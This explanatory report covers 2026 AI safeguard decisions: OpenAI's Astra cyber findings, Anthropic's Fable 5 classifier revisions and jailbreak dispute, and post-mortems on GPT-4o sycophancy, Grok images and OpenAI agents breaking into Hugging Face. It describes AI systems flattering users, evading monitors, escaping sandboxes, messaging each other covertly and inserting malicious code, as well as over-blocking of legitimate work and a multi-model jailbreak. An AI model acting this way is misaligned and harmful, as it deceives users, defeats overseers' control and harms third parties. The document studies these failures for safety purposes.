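OpenAI faced the same problem with cybersecurity in August 2026. After a few days of testing Astra, a model still in development, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

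OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring everything it did as an agent, including during training. OpenAI also paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were ready.

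Some training had already stopped for two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

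The procedure for the most serious alerts from the monitoring system, described in the same post, also follows the "cannot rule out" rule. Staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that an alert is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The most persuasive evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and tools, then supervised the work without contributing ideas. In one test, Astra found new flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. Twelve hours later, the attack worked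 on the public release. In another test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less decisive. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results may not conflict, because different tools, targets and amounts of time can reveal different abilities. The Critical definition refers to many well-defended systems, but OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, so its finding depended partly on a judgement about how far those successes would generalise.

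OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to give approved defenders access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its Daybreak programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with the standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. A defender without approval therefore loses nearly all of this help, even if she needs the demonstration only to convince colleagues that a flaw is serious.

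OpenAI added a monitor to catch unauthorised actions. It examines the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but it runs alongside the model, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack a decoy system instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to attack the decoy in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

In a different simulation, AISI found that Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so AISI was unsure how far these results would apply to real systems.

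Stronger safeguards also refused more harmless requests in biology. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra. Anthropic released Opus 4 without settling the question, but it had built its extra protections in advance, whereas OpenAI had to pause work until it could strengthen its protections.

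### Weighing the cost of safeguards

The argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that the burden of safeguards is usually far smaller than the harm they might prevent. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous capability, and let L be the expected loss if it does and there are no safeguards, allowing for the chance that nobody ever uses the capability. The safeguards prevent a share e of that loss and impose a burden C, which includes the harm from false positives.

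Without safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, the total cost is C + p(1 − e)L. Safeguards are therefore worth their cost if:

p × e × L > C

If C = 1, L = 1,000 and e = 0.9, the break-even value of p is 1/900, or about 0.11%. The developer should use the safeguards unless it is about 99.9% sure that the model lacks the capability.

These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio is plausible. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. At that rate, monitoring $10 million of computation would cost about $2 million, and a loss a thousand times greater would be $2 billion. One scenario OpenAI considered for Astra was an intrusion into international financial systems that would cost several billion dollars.

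| Case | C | L | e | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.11% |
| Safeguards block a lot of valuable work | 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Most attackers can switch to another model | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Loss is a thousand times larger | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 0.00011% |

The last case shows how this reasoning can justify restricting almost anything. No test can rule out a one-in-900,000 chance that a model is dangerous, so anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can argue for restricting a weak chatbot, or even a chemistry textbook.

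Measuring C and e properly prevents some of this. C should include the harm from flaws that defenders fail to fix because a filter blocked their requests, and e should not count harm as prevented if attackers would cause it anyway with other tools. The developer should also assess each additional safeguard separately. Suppose that a second filter adds 1 to C and raises e from 0.9 to 0.95. It prevents only another 5% of the original loss, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 2%. A developer that puts p at 1% should install the first filter but not the second.

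The answer also depends on whose losses count. The developer pays for the computation and loses customers when its safeguards block harmless work, while most of the damage from a cyberattack or a pandemic falls on other people. If the developer counted only a tenth of that damage, its break-even point would rise from 0.11% to 1.1%, and it would leave safeguards off some models that the public would want it to restrict.

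### What better measurement is worth

A more accurate test could spare a developer from restricting harmless models. Suppose that p is 10% in the original example. Without further information, the developer should use safeguards. A perfect test would let it remove them in the 90% of cases in which the model lacked the capability, saving an average of 0.9. No test can therefore be worth more than 0.9 for this decision, which is slightly less than the cost of the safeguards.

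An imperfect test may be worth nothing for deciding whether to remove safeguards. Suppose that a test never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a dangerous model. With p at 10%, a reassuring result justifies removing the safeguards only if the test misses fewer than about 1% of dangerous models. A test that misses 0.5% is worth about 0.45, half as much as a perfect one. If it misses 5%, the developer should keep the safeguards whatever the result. Weak elicitation and possible sandbagging make it hard to show that any test is accurate enough to justify removal. A test that falls short of this standard can still help a developer choose which safeguards to build or decide whether to release the model at all.

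Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access to match the tools available to an attacker. After some agents acted against real systems, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

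### Monitoring is becoming less reliable

The calculation assumes that developers know how much harm their safeguards prevent. For harm that a model causes on its own, this depends heavily on monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains.

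*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on 25 interviews with experts, concluded that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken unless developers intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

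A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarises the results. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. They are also better than earlier models at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do this over very long stretches. They have also become better at escaping weak simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that sees only their actions. The researchers asked the models to do these things, so the results do not show how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

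Less effective monitoring can still be worth using. If e fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the original example, the break-even value of p would rise only from 0.11% to 0.2%. But if the developer knew that the model was dangerous, the expected loss remaining after safeguards would rise from 100 to 500. The inequality only compares releasing a model with and without safeguards, so it cannot show that either option is acceptable. OpenAI has committed to a limit on how far monitoring may deteriorate before the company requires new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but Astra's system card does not specify that limit.

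## A case history of the Claude Fable 5 safeguards in 2026

Tests before release don't fully establish what a model can do or how well its guardrails will work, so the developer has to settle some of these questions while customers are using the model. Anthropic revised Fable 5's guardrails five times between June and November 2026. It disclosed enough for outsiders to see what prompted each revision, how long it took and some of its drawbacks.

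| Date | What prompted the change | What Anthropic did | Time taken | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Its own tests of the model's abilities | Released Fable 5 with very broad filters | About two months after a restricted preview | Fallbacks in up to 5% of sessions |
| 10 June | Protests from AI researchers | Agreed to make hidden limits on AI development visible | A day to decide, with the change starting that week | More false positives |
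| 1 July | A report by Amazon researchers, then US export controls | Retrained the cybersecurity classifier | About three weeks | 19 days without the model, then more interruptions to routine coding |
| 7 August | False positives it had expected at launch | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier | About two months | Any rise in misses is unknown |
| 1 September | Customers' complaints | Let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code | Two months after the stricter classifier | Attackers can use the same help |
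| 9 November | Remaining false positives | Cut blocks again in Fable 5.2 | Ten weeks | Any rise in misses is unknown |

### The launch and its safety margin

Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June, after doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch, it judged them strong enough to release Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners received the same model under the name Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards.

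Anthropic's launch announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety problem because a competitor could release the resulting model without guardrails.

Cybersecurity requests range from plainly harmless to plainly harmful. A request to fix a known bug is near the harmless end, and a request to build a chain of exploits is near the harmful end. Requests to find vulnerabilities fall in between, because both defenders and attackers make them. Classifiers make mistakes close to the boundary where they start blocking, so Anthropic sets that boundary on the harmless side of the ambiguous requests. The requests between the boundary and the ambiguous ones form the safety margin, and Anthropic blocks them although it thinks they are probably fine.

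The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are weak and work only on requests that the classifier would barely have blocked. If the margin is wide, a weak jailbreak reaches only material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution. This makes a reported bypass hard for outsiders to interpret. They can see that the model answered a request that should have been blocked, but they have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of how far the answer was from anything dangerous.

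Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions doesn't show that the fallbacks affected some users far more than others. *Claude Fable 5*, by CovertSwarm, a security firm that tried the model after launch, points out that a general office worker would hardly notice the fallbacks, but that for security workers the affected 5% is their job. If, for illustration, security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted nine in ten of them, those interruptions would affect only 1.8% of all sessions, but a security tester would meet one in almost every session.

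People inside the company also thought the filters were too strict. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy". Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

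### Hidden limits on AI development

Anthropic mentioned one more Fable 5 guardrail only in the model's 319-page system card. When the system detected a request about building the most advanced language models, it weakened Fable's answer without telling the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

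AI researchers began protesting within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, although they were frustrating. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, telling his followers that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

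Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case of people who regard AI safety as a cover for monopoly. A guardrail that looks self-interested can therefore damage trust in better-justified guardrails.

Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding them. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it takes time to make one robust enough. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower set of requests, which the company said let it ship quickly with very few false positives. It warned that false positives might increase as it refined the new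 classifiers.

This explanation is plausible, but it leaves out a disadvantage of secrecy for the developer. Users who see a notice can report a mistaken block, but those who get a poor answer because of a hidden guardrail will probably blame the model or their own question and report nothing. Anthropic's estimate of very few false positives would therefore have been difficult to check.

The revision dealt with Lambert's complaint and left Howard's untouched. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

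### The Amazon report and the export controls

The next signal was the jailbreak report from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Amazon warned senior officials on Thursday 11 June, two days after launch, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which compiles reports from several American news outlets. A source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not discuss the details.

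On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those living in the United States and some of its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

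The new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic said that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. But it also interrupted more routine coding, and some users complained in July that the model had become less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model had not changed and that a classifier was sending its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. These users had mistaken false positives for a weaker model, even though Anthropic was now telling them about fallbacks.

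The 99% figure measures how well the repair stops one known technique, not how well the classifier would stop a new one. In laboratory experiments, retrained classifiers have done worse on altered attacks than on familiar ones.

### The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Less capable models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

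The comparison is strong evidence about the particular answers in Amazon's report, and anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat it. It also raises a problem for the government's remedy, because barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not take this ability away from people who could use Kimi.

The other models' success on the reported problems is weak evidence about the technique's potential, because a method that unlocks modest answers might unlock dangerous ones with more work. Anthropic based its conclusion that the technique exposed no unique abilities on its own assessment of its product.

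Officials also had to act before most of this evidence existed. On 12 June they knew that researchers at a major technology company had bypassed the safeguards within days of release, and that Anthropic itself had described the underlying model as capable of causing serious damage without those safeguards. If there was even a modest chance that the bypass went deeper, a short suspension could have been justified. The case for a long suspension is weaker, because each day of testing without a worse finding made the danger less likely while the disruption to users kept growing.

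Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the hours before the order. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove it, and that nobody had told it beforehand of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes were a final deadline after a day of argument. According to Politico, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the talks to argue that the bypass was narrow and not universal. In the administration's account, the company declined a chance to act, while Anthropic's position was that officials had not shown it a danger that justified acting.

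Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of having already used the same technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that it blocks access from inside China and that the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company. If the suspicion was correct, attackers had obtained the method unusually quickly, but how much they gained would still depend on whether it produced anything that other models could not.

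The export controls were also too broad for the problem. They covered Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted its cybersecurity safeguards. For two weeks, some of the people protecting important software lost access to their strongest tool because of a flaw in a filter they did not use. The government may have been more concerned about foreign access to the underlying model than about the filter, but Amazon's report gave a different reason.

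CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so its view of the original safeguards supports Anthropic's side of the argument. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no figures. Safeguards can also be very strong overall and still have a serious weakness.

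Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted officials to use a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this order did not meet that standard. According to Financial Express, the administration and Britain's AI Security Institute had both reviewed Fable 5 before launch. The dispute still arose, partly because nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak had to be before officials should intervene.

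After the episode, Anthropic changed its procedures as well as its classifier. It started work on a shared severity scale and promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and committed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

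### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic had known since launch that its biology filter was too broad, so it did not need an outside report to prompt a change. On 7 August it announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests.

Staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution (its written rules) to describe harmless uses in detail. Anthropic says users should now be able to ask about topics such as lab results, symptoms and biology in an educational context. Health professionals can also get more help with clinical tasks.

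A rewritten rule has no effect until staff retrain the classifier on examples that reflect it. Suppose a new rule permits questions about a patient's own blood test. Staff need examples labeled "harmless" that mention high white-cell counts or bacterial cultures, and others that use similar words in a request to grow a dangerous organism. Training on both should help the classifier distinguish requests by their purpose rather than by the word "bacteria".

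The 85% reduction is large partly because the original safeguards were so strict. Many of the early false positives were easy to recognise, such as the reporter's question about what protein is. The remaining ones are probably harder to recognise, because a vaccine researcher's question can closely resemble one from someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. The weaker model did improve, from Opus 4.8 at launch to the newer Opus 5 by August. A better substitute reduces the harm from each false positive, even if there are just as many of them.

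Anthropic did not give a figure for misses before and after the update. It said only that the retrained classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, which allows for some decline in detection. Even a small decline would matter in biology, because Anthropic had made the filter broad on the grounds that a single misuse could be catastrophic.

### Access for vetted biologists and defenders

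A better classifier cannot remove every false positive, because a company's authorised security tester and a criminal may both ask for an exploit for the same program. Anthropic therefore said in July that it expected to block this kind of work in Fable until it had better ways to limit it to known good actors.

Its solution is to check the person instead of the request. At launch, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access to a version without the biology safeguards in the following weeks. The cybersecurity safeguards would stay in place for them. Biologists have no obvious need for exploits, and removing only the relevant safeguards limits the damage if somebody steals an account or obtains one under false pretences.

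By 1 September, vetted biologists could apply to use the new Mythos 5.1 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, but security professionals had to wait longer. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommended that those whose work Fable would block should use Opus 5 through the Cyber Verification Program, which would offer Mythos 5.1 "in the near future". By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes and was accepting applications for Mythos through either.

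Customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos through a product called Claude Security, even if they have not joined the cyber programme. According to Help Net Security, the product scans code for vulnerabilities, watches for changes and tracks whether the customer has fixed the flaws. This limits what customers can do with the model instead of relying only on who they are. A firm's defenders can find flaws in its code without anyone having an open-ended conversation in which they could ask the model for an attack.

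Verification also produces errors. An independent researcher or a small charity may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a large drug company, while a malicious employee of that company may pass. Anthropic's figures on blocks do not count people whose applications it rejects or who never apply, so they leave out some of the burden the safeguards now place on legitimate users.

Anthropic's rule of keeping all traffic for 30 days was awkward for companies that did not want a supplier to hold their confidential data. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the data in customer-controlled cloud infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic said it would still be able to police malicious use, and planned to introduce the system later in the year.

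### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Cybersecurity false positives continued to draw complaints through the summer. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presents the Fable 5.1 release as an effort to address such concerns. Anthropic said some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

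Part of this reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write, for any user, but it still may not look for them in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The distinction is imperfect because the source code of much important software is public, so attackers can read it too. But it is practical, because a classifier can usually tell from the material which kind of search the user wants.

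An export ban was imposed in June partly because a model had pointed out software vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed a more capable model to do this for all users, at least in source code, while still forbidding it to write exploits. The change is consistent with Anthropic's view that the behaviour in Amazon's report was low-risk, and with its policy of allowing the model to find flaws that other widely available models can find.

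Fable 5.1 nevertheless kept a wide safety margin. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5.

Outside testers looked for signs that the looser rules had made attacks easier. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the model and sent more than 6,500 requests, but found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained an exploit by combining individually permissible help from Fable with work by a weaker model. Classifiers that judge each conversation separately have difficulty detecting this because no single conversation has to break the rules. Anthropic believes the weaker model supplied the critical steps and could probably have done as well without Fable.

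These tests make it unlikely that the change created a universal jailbreak that is easy to find. If skilled testers needed 25 hours on average to find such a jailbreak, 74 hours of searching would miss it only about 5% of the time. The tests are only weak evidence against a jailbreak that takes hundreds of hours to find. It is also reassuring that Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker as Fable 5, although that result covers only the kinds of attack the software can generate.

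Anthropic recorded 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early use of its chat, coding and office products. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total under Fable 5.1. Most biology research and exploit writing remained blocked.

Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against distillation. A company can therefore loosen some filters and tighten others in the same release, and a single figure for total blocks will not show both changes.

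### What a fall in blocks measures

Multiplying Anthropic's percentages gives only a rough estimate of the total change, because Anthropic measured them on different products at different times. If biology blocks fell by 85% in August and the remainder fell by 40% in November, 9% of the original number would be left. Two successive 60% cuts in cybersecurity blocks would leave 16%.

The starting point also matters because the July classifier made more false alarms than the launch version. Suppose, for illustration, that it had raised cybersecurity blocks by half. A 60% cut from that higher level would leave blocks only 40% below where they were in June, and part of the later improvement would simply reverse the increase caused by the July repair.

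Some of the reported figures may also count the same improvement twice. Axios listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the benefits of Fable 5.1. But according to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The September figure is therefore probably the August improvement measured against the launch, rather than a second cut of the same size.

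The number of blocked requests can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate. ITPro describes the 60% cut in blocks in Fable 5.1 as a fall in false positives, but it also quotes Anthropic as saying that part of the cut came from allowing vulnerability searches. For example, if 100 blocks became 40, and 35 of the 60 that disappeared were searches the new rules permit, then only 25 of the other 65 disappeared, a fall of 38%. Both changes would help users, but only the fall in other blocks would show that the classifier had become better at applying its rules.

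The number of blocks can also fall because users change their behaviour. A security tester who is blocked every day may switch to another company's model or stop asking Fable for this kind of help. Her blocks then disappear from the total, although the guardrail has not improved for her. Perla's account of customers wanting to rely less on Claude suggests that this may have happened to some extent, but it does not show how often.

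A comparison between Fable and Mythos avoids some of these problems, because the two share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. Paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks. This is the clearest measurement in this history of how much false positives reduce performance, because both models attempted the same tasks and no users could drop out. The test covers only one kind of work, and the safeguards may affect customers doing other work much less.

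One product's history is limited evidence of how other companies' revisions will go. Anthropic had a strong second model to take over blocked requests, which made broad filters easier for customers to tolerate. The government's intervention also put unusual pressure on Anthropic to make one of the repairs quickly.

The largest gap in the record is how many harmful requests the classifiers fail to block. The number of blocks could fall while these misses rise, fall or stay the same. The company could narrow this gap by testing each version against the same secret set of harmful requests and publishing the share that got through. It ran a similar test on Fable 5.1, but the classifiers reached the maximum score. That test therefore cannot show whether a later version is safer, and it would detect a decline only if the classifiers began to miss requests as easy as those in the test.

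## Investigations of failures in live and internal use

When a guardrail misses harmful behaviour, people usually discover it by running into its effects. The developer may then publish a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and what it has changed. Three failures from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to show who noticed each problem, how long that took and whether the first fix worked.

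| Failure | When it began | Who noticed | First fix | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | 24 April 2025 | Users, and OpenAI staff watching early use | New instructions to the model after three days | OpenAI withdrew the update a day later, which ended the problem |
| Grok made sexualised images of real people | Late December 2025 | Users, victims and journalists | Limited the feature on X to paying subscribers | No |
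| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Agents first left messages for each other on 12 May 2026; the break-in began on 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security team | Rebuilt a shared server in early July, before the break-in | No |

### GPT-4o and the ratings that rewarded flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and many asked it for personal advice.

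The fault came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

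Suppose, for illustration, that a user asks about a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The candid answer scores higher when w is below one third, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above it. A modest change in the weights can therefore lead training to favor flattery across a vast number of conversations, even if nobody decided that flattery was good. OpenAI believes something similar happened. Its main reward signal had been limiting flattery, and several changes that each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened that signal.

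OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. But that test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to repeat the mistake made in training. OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

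Users quickly noticed the problem, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure was easy to reverse because the old version still existed and OpenAI controlled every copy of the new one, though the rollback could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

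OpenAI took longer to prevent a repeat than to roll back the update. It added sycophancy to its launch tests, said it would sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and committed to stopping a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. This last rule will cause some false alarms. Their number depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

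OpenAI's explanation also improved with time. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said little about the cause except that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin", but compared the fuller account published three days later to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

### Grok's image editing and a series of partial restrictions

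Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

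Users did this with plain requests, without a sophisticated jailbreak. Anyone on X could see the answers, so people noticed the problem quickly, but stopping it took longer. xAI had offered a "spicy" setting for adult material in its image generator since the previous summer, so the failure came partly from what the company had chosen to allow, as well as from filter mistakes. Its announcements in January described new restrictions but not the tests it had run before launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had missed the risk or accepted it.

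On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, and those who could were easier to identify. But subscribers could still make them, and the separate Grok app remained open to other users. The British prime minister's office said the change merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

X announced a stricter rule on 14 January under which Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Reuters reporters then tested Grok on photographs of themselves and their colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in one round of tests that month and for 29 of 43 in a later round, often after the reporters had said that the person did not consent. The restriction covered one way of reaching the model, which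 could still produce such images when reached in other ways.

Regulators acted about as quickly as the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, as did California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Each of the company's new restrictions came while this pressure was growing, so the pressure probably mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the public anger behind it.

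### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. The test requires an AI agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the guardrails that stop customers from using them this way. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a shared internal server that could reach the internet.

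The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **12 May:** An agent leaves a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file.
- **Late May:** Agents find a way to reach the internet through the server. An OpenAI team sees one of them using it and exchanging messages.
- **4–8 July:** Heavy use by agents crashes the server. Security staff remove exposed passwords, block one known route to greater access and rebuild the server, which happens to erase the messages. Tests resume, and agents soon regain internet access and start a new message board.
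- **11–12 July:** Agents use previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and then take control of much more of its system.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, announces it without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19–21 July:** An alert about unusual account activity leads OpenAI to the agents, which have by now gained control of one of its own research clusters. It connects them to Hugging Face the next day and tells the public the day after.

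The repair in early July failed because it addressed only an outage and a set of security holes. The staff in charge did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate, although colleagues had seen signs of this in May. They could therefore close the holes they had found without asking why agents kept looking for new ones. If those colleagues saw the signs on 26 May, when the first internet access occurred, OpenAI had the evidence 54 days before the alert of 19 July.

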